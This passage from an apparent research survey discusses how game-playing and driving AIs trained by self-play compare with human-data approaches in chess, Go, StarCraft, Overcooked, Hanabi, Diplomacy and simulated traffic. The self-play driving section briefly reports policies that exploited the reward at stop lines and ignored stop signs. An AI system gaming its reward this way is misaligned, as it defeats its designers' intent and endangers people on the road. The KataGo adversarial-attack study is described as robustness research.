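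In Go, much of what AlphaGo Zero discovered was already familiar to people. After three hours of training it played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and how to keep a group of stones alive. Silver and colleagues found that five common human joseki, which are standard sequences of corner moves, also appeared during self-play. After 47 hours, the program's most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play often. Later it played a previously unknown variation more often.

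AlphaGo Zero learned things in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it by one stone, in a zigzag across the board. The fleeing player escapes only if the ladder runs into a helpful stone. Ladders are among the first things that human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A program can therefore be advanced in most respects and still lack knowledge that a teacher would expect of any beginner. The delay may have to do with the network's design. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so the network needs many layers to relate a group to a stone on the far side of the board.

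Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, reacted more dramatically to the new style of play after losing to AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Master, too, had begun by learning from human games.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or harmed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. They found that decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became more common, and after the programs' arrival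 these new moves were associated with better decisions.

*Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that help to explain the improvement. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free Go engine based on deep learning came out. The gain exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The other study compared players who had access to such an engine with players serving in the Korean Army, who had none. The soldiers did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it unlikely that professional play was improving for some unrelated reason.

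The army study resembles the strict test of an explainable strategy but doesn't meet it, because players can make better moves without understanding them. A professional can memorise the engine's reply to a common opening and play it for years without knowing why it is good. The quality scores also come from a program of the same general kind as those the players had studied, so players would score well for copying its mistakes, though a superhuman program probably makes few that matter.

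People have learned only part of what makes the programs strong. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has ever had an Elo rating above 3,900, more than 1,200 points below AlphaGo Zero's. Much of that difference must come from calculation, because AlphaGo Zero's rating also falls well below 3,900 without search. The network's judgement of a single position is therefore easier for people to match than its speed, which lets it judge thousands of positions in a few seconds.

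### Finding human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human ideas inside AlphaZero's network. Researchers had already found understandable concepts in networks that classify images or process text, but those networks learn from human data, so the concepts might come from the data. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so finding human concepts in its network would rule out this explanation. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, co-authored the paper.

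The main method was a linear probe, which looks for a human concept in the numbers inside a network, called activations. AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive blocks, each of which produces 16,384 of them. For a concept such as mobility, a score for how freely a player's pieces can move, the probe is

g = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations from one block, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Suppose only two weights are nonzero, 0.5 and −0.2, and the matching activations are 4 and 3. With b = 0, the probe's estimate is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the true mobility score is 1.5, the error is 0.1.

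McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 recorded games and computed the true value of each concept with ordinary chess software. The concepts included the parts of Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety, and 116 others that the researchers programmed themselves. They then fitted each probe's weights to keep the squared errors small, with a penalty for every nonzero weight so that the probe would rely on few activations. This was meant to stop the probe from computing a concept that the network had not computed itself.

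They scored probes for graded concepts by r², which is 1 when a probe's estimates on new positions are all perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average every time. As a control, they fitted probes directly to the network's input, because finding a concept that can be read from the raw board, such as the number of pieces, reveals nothing about what the network has learned. They also fitted probes to random numbers to check that the method would not find concepts in meaningless data.

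Many human concepts were easier to find in the trained network than in the input. Probes for many concepts began to grow more accurate around step 32,000 of the million training steps, about when AlphaZero's choice of openings was changing rapidly. By step 64,000, a probe of the network's tenth block could predict Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with an r² above 0.75, meaning its squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. A second training run, from a new random start, gave very similar results.

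The network's estimate of who was winning also developed in roughly the order a chess teacher would introduce the ideas. Early in training, it depended mostly on the number and value of the pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later. However, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero did not otherwise retrace the history of human chess.

Some concepts never became easy to find, especially those about pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the bishop. Others became easy to find and then harder. Late in training, a linear formula became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's measure of material imbalance from the network's later blocks. This looks like the downward part of Olah's curve, in which a strong network stops using a human concept, but the network may instead have combined the concept with others in a way that a linear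 formula can't separate, or used it in early blocks and then discarded it.

McGrath and colleagues selected the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall assessment was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish automatically searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so its network has to account for the threat. In this case the network differed from a human-designed formula because it worked with a different kind of search, not because it had never seen a human game.

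A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something else that tends to accompany it. Researchers also have to choose the concepts beforehand, so they cannot use probes to discover an idea that people don't have. The positions came from human games, so the results don't show how well human concepts describe the stranger positions that AlphaZero reaches in self-play.

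Another reason for caution about Olah's curve is that McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network alone, but call AlphaZero superhuman when the network is combined with search. If the chess network, like AlphaGo Zero's, is much weaker without search, the concepts they found belong to a system closer to human level than AlphaZero's match results suggest.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether a Leela Chess Zero network trained on self-play games uses the information that probes find in it. The network chose moves without a search program, and they wanted to know whether it had learned to consider future moves internally or relied only on rules of thumb about the current position.

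Leela's network made this easier because it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on puzzles that require looking ahead and on slightly altered versions with different solutions. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move. Copying made little difference for most squares, but it greatly reduced the chance of the correct move for certain squares that mattered only later in the solution, such as the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply.

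They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a simple probe identified the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than a probe on its own, because changing the activations changed the choice of move as the explanation predicted. It also concerns a familiar habit, thinking "if I go there, she goes there, and then I go there". But Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter, and they traced it only a few moves deep. It is much less clear how the network compares two quiet positions, where no forced sequence settles which is better.

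### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes begin with a concept that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, and teach them to chess grandmasters.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because whatever separated the versions was probably something that AlphaZero had learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference and that a list of weights, v, could represent it. They looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights such that

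v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred line and of a rejected one. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present throughout the preferred line. For plans whose purpose is to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

This method produces many candidates, including some that apply to a single position and some that every chess player knows. To remove the first kind, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, then trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because a useful concept should help the student more than random positions do. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

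To remove familiar concepts, Schut and colleagues compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, using 17,184 positions from each. In the block where they later looked for concepts, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. The surviving concepts were therefore "new" only in a limited sense. One included a bishop move that provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns, which the researchers acknowledge is a familiar idea. They thought the queen sacrifice that this move prepared, which came several moves later, might be new.

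Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2,600 and 2,700 and three between 2,700 and 2,800. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
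|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. They described some of AlphaZero's plans as clever and others as "not natural", and could often explain a plan's purpose once they had seen it. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players rely on general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero readily departs from them when something else works better.

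The numbers are small, however, and the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues had tested their student network against one trained on random positions, but they gave no grandmaster random AlphaZero positions to study. Some of the improvement might therefore come from practice, a general feel for AlphaZero's style or an easier second set of puzzles. Learning also failed in one case, where a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about accepting a loss of material for more space but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is slightly more cautious than the preprint, saying that the results "suggest" rather than "show" an improvement.

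The study is still evidence that people can learn some of what a self-taught program has learned. It is hard to say how much, because the researchers had selected concepts that at least another network could learn. They also taught by example and found the concepts difficult to put into words. Their closest description of one was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is too vague for choosing a move. The grandmasters may therefore have learned a skill that they could not explain to others.

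### The weakness in KataGo

Experts can also study a self-taught program for years without noticing a serious flaw. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. Yet the attacker played Go so poorly that amateurs could easily beat it.

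The attacker's most effective strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, and then gradually surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Once the researchers had seen this strategy, people could understand it well enough to use it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned it and beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

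Professionals had been using KataGo to study Go, but its ordinary play had not revealed the flaw to them. Someone who predicted its moves well in normal games would have been badly wrong about its moves in games that exploited the flaw. The researchers found the flaw by training a program to search for ways to beat KataGo, not by examining its internals.

The weakness was harder to fix than to describe. KataGo's developers added examples of such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Each gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the program with the added positions, 81% against the one trained against repeated attackers, and 78% against the one with the new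 design. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

Blaming the flaw on the absence of human games would require more evidence. A strong human player would notice that a huge group was in danger, but such rings are also rare in human games, so a network trained to copy those games would have few examples to learn from. That network might have the same weakness, or it might play too badly for anyone to look for one.

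### Equally strong networks with and without human games

Almost none of this research compares how well people can understand self-taught and human-trained networks of equal strength. McGrath, Jenner and Schut, each working with colleagues, examined self-taught networks but did not run the same tests on an equally strong human-trained one. Silver and colleagues did train two networks of the same design, but they compared the networks' moves and playing strength, not what people could decode from them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues came closest to matching strength, but they measured only how well the networks predicted people's moves.

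The missing experiment looks feasible in chess, at least at club level. Researchers could take a Maia network and an early Leela network of about the same strength, run McGrath's probes on both, and ask players to predict each network's moves. If the probes detected human concepts equally well in both networks, that would suggest the concepts come from the game itself, since any good player needs to know whether the king is safe. The positions would have to come from self-play as well as human games, because human positions alone would favour the network trained on them.

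## Games and driving with human partners, 2019–2025

A chess program can win with a move that nobody understands, but when a program has a human partner who must act on its move, both can lose if the partner misunderstands it. From 2019, researchers studied this problem in video games, card games, the board game Diplomacy and simulated traffic.

### Why self-play suits competition better than cooperation

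Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play works so well in such games. Given enough computation, a sound self-play algorithm approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so a program that has found one doesn't need to know anything about people. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option at random a third of the time breaks even against everyone, including someone who always plays rock.

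A person's mistakes can hurt a program when the two cooperate, but not when they compete. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a branch where it will get at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the branch where good play by both would earn 8 points, but they get 1, the worst result in the game, if the person makes a mistake.

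Two players who each play perfectly with their own training partners can fail when paired with each other. In a simple example, one player sees a card, A or B, and flashes a red or green light. The other sees only the light and has to name the card, and they share 1 point if the answer is right. One pair trained by self-play settles on red for A and green for B, while another settles on the reverse. Each pair is right every time, but if they swap partners, every answer is wrong. More self-play would not help, because both pairs already have a perfect score. A single record of two people playing the game successfully would show which convention they use.

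Researchers now test language models on games of this kind. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback for players who don't know which one their partner follows.

### Human games in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. A match between two players is zero-sum, so human conventions shouldn't matter to an equilibrium strategy. But good strategies are hard to find, because there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and thousands of steps in a game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will play worse at first, and random exploration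 is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions needed to make aircraft worthwhile.

AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that Vinyals and his colleagues built at DeepMind, first learned by imitation from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained by RL in a "league" of opponents that included its own earlier versions and programs trained to find its weaknesses. Plain self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies without improving, because strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A.

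Human games continued to influence AlphaStar during RL. The training algorithm penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network, and sometimes rewarded it for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player had. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data in a smaller experiment, using an Elo scale on which a player that never acts is rated 0.

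| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with the penalty | 1,400 |
| Imitation, then RL with the penalty and the build-order rewards | 1,540 |

In this experiment, RL without human data produced a player weaker than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which was rated 418. When RL started from a player trained to imitate humans, it raised that player's rating by only 84 points. Adding a penalty for moving away from human play raised the rating by another 380.

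The experiment used one map, one match-up and limited training, so it doesn't show how far RL without human data would get with more computation. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, beat a professional team without starting from human games. But its designers had simplified some of the rules. They had also used expert knowledge to design its rewards carefully, as *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out, so the program still relied on what people knew about the game.

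The full AlphaStar trained for 44 days, then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, with limits on how quickly it could act. The version trained only by imitation had ranked above 84% of human players, and DeepMind reported that the final version ranked above 99.8% of active players. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these matches don't show how AlphaStar would fare against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

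### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks try to serve as many onion soups as they can before time runs out, earning 20 points for each. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and put it in a dish. The kitchens are laid out so that the cooks get in each other's way or depend on each other.

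The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained an imitation network on half of the data and used it as the partner for an agent learning by RL. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for a person during testing. For comparison, they trained agents by self-play and in a population of other agents.

The self-taught agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the stand-in for a person, they struggled to match a plain imitation network, while the agent trained with the human model did much better. Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner also significantly outscored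 two people playing together.

Some of the failures were easy to see. In one kitchen, the self-taught agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually moved as though its partner would always go round in one direction, and kept colliding with the person until they gave way. People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in the simulated tests.

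Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation network had helped only because it behaved more randomly than a self-taught agent, which would have exposed its training partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely because training in a varied population had not solved the problem. Later work suggests that the right kind of variety can help a lot. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. Only CoMeDi, which was trained to handle a diverse set of conventions, scored above the average for people paired with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

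Even a varied set of high-scoring strategies doesn't include everything that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a pool of self-taught partners ignored this and added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. Its training partners had aimed for the highest score, so none of them preferred tomatoes. An agent can't infer such preferences from the rules of the game, so someone has to record them or think of them in advance.

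### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, and they lose a life whenever someone plays a wrong card. A player can use a turn and one of a limited supply of hint tokens to point out which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number.

Agents trained together can reach superhuman scores by giving hints an extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. Carroll and colleagues cite a different system in which "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable. A person who took either hint literally would miss its extra meaning.

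Such a convention is hard to predict because the choice of colour is arbitrary, so skill at Hanabi doesn't help a newcomer guess it. But it is very easy to explain. Anyone can follow the rule about blue after hearing it once, although an agent may combine many such rules in a full game.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, proposed a way to avoid arbitrary conventions without using human data. The method, other-play, relies on the fact that swapping the card colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game. At the start of each training game, the algorithm shuffles the colours as one player sees them. If one agent hints "blue", the other may see "green", so the agents can't rely on a special meaning for blue.

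Suppose the second player in the game with two lights can also decline to name the card and receive a guaranteed 0.6 points. With the colours shuffled at random, any red-green convention is right only half the time and earns 0.5 points on average, so other-play leads the agent to decline, which is sensible with a stranger. But people who share a convention earn 1 point every time, and the agent cannot learn from other-play which convention they share.

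*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained this way usually hint a number to indicate a playable card, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. The researchers also wanted an agent that relied on colour hints for comparison, but found it difficult to train one naturally, so they gave the agent an extra 0.25 points for each colour hint. This small change to the reward replaced one convention with another, without any examples of people using the new one.

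### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy combines competition with cooperation, and is one of the games for which Marcus had doubted that AlphaZero's machinery would be enough. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. In "no-press" Diplomacy, the players cannot talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

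In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play alone. A turn with many units can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA used one network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate their value. It then calculated an approximate equilibrium among the proposals.

DORA first played a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It scored 87% in 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction that reduces the effect of luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games, so DORA was still far from an unbeatable equilibrium strategy. Like KataGo in Go, it was a self-taught program that could beat the best human players and still have serious weaknesses.

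DORA did much worse in the seven-player game. If no one wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average 14.3% each. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. One copy of SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Each program did badly when the other six players all followed the other program's way of playing.

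Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again from a different random start. One copy of either version scored only 3% to 8% when it played with six copies of the other. Both versions had learned by the same method, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the low scores. They had probably learned incompatible conventions, as the two pairs did with their coloured lights.

### Adding a penalty for departing from human play

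Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a search method, piKL, that looks for strong moves without straying too far from human ones. First, a network learns to imitate people. Its policy, τ, is called the anchor. The search then looks for a policy, π, that maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

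D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows quickly when π often chooses actions that people almost never choose. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. At λ = 0 only the reward counts, and at a very large λ the program simply imitates people.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and search estimates their values at 0.5 and 0.6. The best policy multiplies each human probability by e^(value/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It chooses B 11% of the time when λ is 1, 23% when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. The penalty matters most when moves have similar values, where following human habits reduces the expected value only slightly.

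Jacob and colleagues tested several weights (λ) in Diplomacy for a penalty on departing from human play. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and was about 6% more accurate at predicting people. The light penalty therefore increased strength, while the heavier one gave up some strength for accuracy. Pure RL agents predicted people poorly. The most probable order from DORA, one such agent, matched the human one 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for an agent that began with human games before RL.

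The same paper revises the earlier finding that search makes the Maia chess networks worse at predicting people. Jacob and colleagues used a small search that stayed closer to the network's original probabilities. This raised the accuracy of the strongest Maia network they tested from 53.2% to 54.3%, and some settings won more than 90% of games against the network alone while still predicting people better. Strong players look ahead too, so some search makes a program more like them. But when the researchers let the search depart further from human play, accuracy fell to 52.4%.

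### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues built the penalty into self-play training as well as search for a program called Diplodocus. During training, the simulated players had different values of λ, so some stayed very close to human play while others were freer to seek reward. In matches, Diplodocus planned for this mixture of players but chose its own moves with a low λ, usually 0.0001. Human data therefore mainly informed its model of the other players.

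Two versions, Low and High, joined DORA and BRBot in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. BRBot was trained to do as well as possible against pure imitators. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The table also gives results from games among a varied set of programs. DNVI is like DORA but starts with networks trained on human games. DNVI-NPU also keeps using the human-trained network to propose moves during self-play.

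| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor during training and play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor during training and play | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Training opponents | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI-NPU | Start, and moves proposed in self-play | 20% | – |
| DNVI | Start only | 15% | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Starting training from human play made little difference on its own, raising the score among programs from 13% to 15%. As training went on, DNVI moved away from human play, just as DORA did. In AlphaStar's experiment, by contrast, most of the benefit of human data came from the human start, and continuing to keep the program close to human play added less. This may be because a human start mainly helps a program find a good strategy, which was the hard part in StarCraft. In Diplomacy, a program must also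 keep following conventions that the other players share.

Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, while DORA ranked 32nd. The standard errors in the games with people were three or four percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between Diplodocus and DORA but could explain the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown Diplodocus to be better than the best human players. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

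### Self-play driving

Drivers have their own destinations, but they all benefit from keeping to the same side of the road. A self-taught driving system could learn a different convention from the one people use, which would make it dangerous among people even if it drove very well among copies of itself.

In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. A single policy, trained without human driving data, controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians on synthetic maps. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting driving as "naturalistic and cautious". This appears to contradict the results from Hanabi and Diplomacy.

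One likely explanation is that people had put many driving conventions into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow used nine separately tuned reward terms, and its developers also varied the simulated conditions. An agent rewarded for keeping to the correct lane can learn a human convention without a recording of anyone driving. Similarly, a reward of 0.25 points per hint produced an agent that used colours in Hanabi. A cautious driver also depends less on guessing what others will do, because leaving extra room is safe under many conventions.

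Gigaflow's agents also trained with a range of reward weights, so the policy encountered different driving styles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* suggests that this variety matters more than the amount of training. It reports tests of planners trained by self-play for 10¹¹ steps, with either a simple reward or a more detailed one. The planners drove both in self-play traffic and among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. More self-play did not close the gap in their performance between the two kinds of traffic.

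Other researchers have found Gigaflow's results hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied Gigaflow's ideas to a map of Tartu, Estonia, again without human driving data. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they did worse than Gigaflow on the simulation benchmarks CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Without human demonstrations, policies have to learn to obey stop signs and traffic lights from the reward. Their reliance on cooperation is unsurprising, since they had trained only with copies of themselves.

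### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues replaced most of this reward design with a little human data. Their reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained an imitation network on a small sample of human driving, then trained a policy through self-play on about 60 years of simulated driving, penalising it for departing from the imitation network.

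The tests placed the policy in recorded human traffic, where every other road user repeated their original movements. A policy trained by self-play without human demonstrations caused a collision in 2.1% of these tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training reduced this to 0.7%. An imitation system trained on 52 days of data caused collisions in 1.6%.

The benefit was smaller on other measures. The policy completed 96.7% of tests without colliding or leaving the road when it had no demonstrations, and 96.8% with 30 minutes of them. Collisions fell, but departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. With 10 minutes of data, the completion rate fell to 94.1%, perhaps because the imitation network was a poor guide. With 30 hours, it rose to 97.6%.

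The recorded road users could not react, so the test measures how well the policy fits in with what people did, but not how well it negotiates with them. Even the version without demonstrations used some human data, since its starting positions and destinations came from real traffic. Both versions therefore had the same information about where people drive, and differed in whether they had examples of how to drive.

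Researchers disagree about whether to use examples of human driving at all. *SPACeR* (2025) treats divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and uses a large imitation model to reward human-like driving during self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalising departures from human driving prevents a policy from exploring beyond the recorded demonstrations. *SHRED* (2026) also avoids demonstrations, and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards and ways of moving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to driving from images and reports that, after some adaptation, the skills carry over to real-world observations. These systems may reduce the need for recorded driving, but their designers still have to supply the conventions of the road some other way.

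### When human data is a ceiling and when it describes the task

Human data describes part of the task when the best strategy depends on people's habits. This is true of Hanabi and driving, where an action's value depends on how partners interpret it, and a program that lacks human data may be solving a different problem. In chess, the best strategy against a perfect opponent would be the same whatever habits people had. Human games are evidence about which moves are good, and a program can gather its own evidence by playing.

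The same data can still become a ceiling if a program copies people's actions too closely. TerraZero's objection is strongest when λ is large or people rarely make the best move. But a KL penalty allows unusual moves. If people choose one move a million times as often as another, the program becomes equally likely to choose either when the rare move's value is higher by λ × log(1,000,000). On a scale where a win is worth 1, the required advantage is about 0.14 at λ = 0.01 and about 13.8 at λ = 1, which is larger than any move could have. The search must also include the move, and in Diplomacy piKL included only up to 30 of the actions to which its human-trained network gave the highest probabilities.

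Using human data to model the partner leaves more room for improvement than using it to choose the program's own moves. The Overcooked agent trained with a human model used the data this way, and in some kitchens people scored higher with it than with each other. Its success depended on the quality of that model. In two kitchens where the model imitated people poorly, the agent did only about as well as the best self-taught one.

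## How imitation can fall short of its teachers or surpass them, 2010–2025

In two of the Overcooked kitchens, the network trained to copy people copied them poorly. This happens often in imitation learning, and it makes an example ceiling harder to detect, because a system that plays worse than its teachers may have copied them badly rather than reached a limit set by their skill. There are also several ways for a system trained on people's examples to do better than all of those people.

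### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, which mostly show the car near the middle of its lane. Sooner or later the program steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge of the road. It has few examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from anything in the recordings.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

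J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, so lower is better. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the copy's cost can exceed the expert's by up to 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake cost at most 1 and led to no others, the extra cost would be at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because the copy may never recover from a mistake. It has about a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. If it then incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is about 50 steps on average, the expected extra cost is about 4.9, or roughly half the bound. Doubling the task's length roughly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps left after it, so the bound quadruples to 40.

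In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). A program first learns from the expert's own runs. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The program learns from the old and new examples together, then repeats the process. In the driving example, the training data would soon include examples of how to steer away from the edge of the road.

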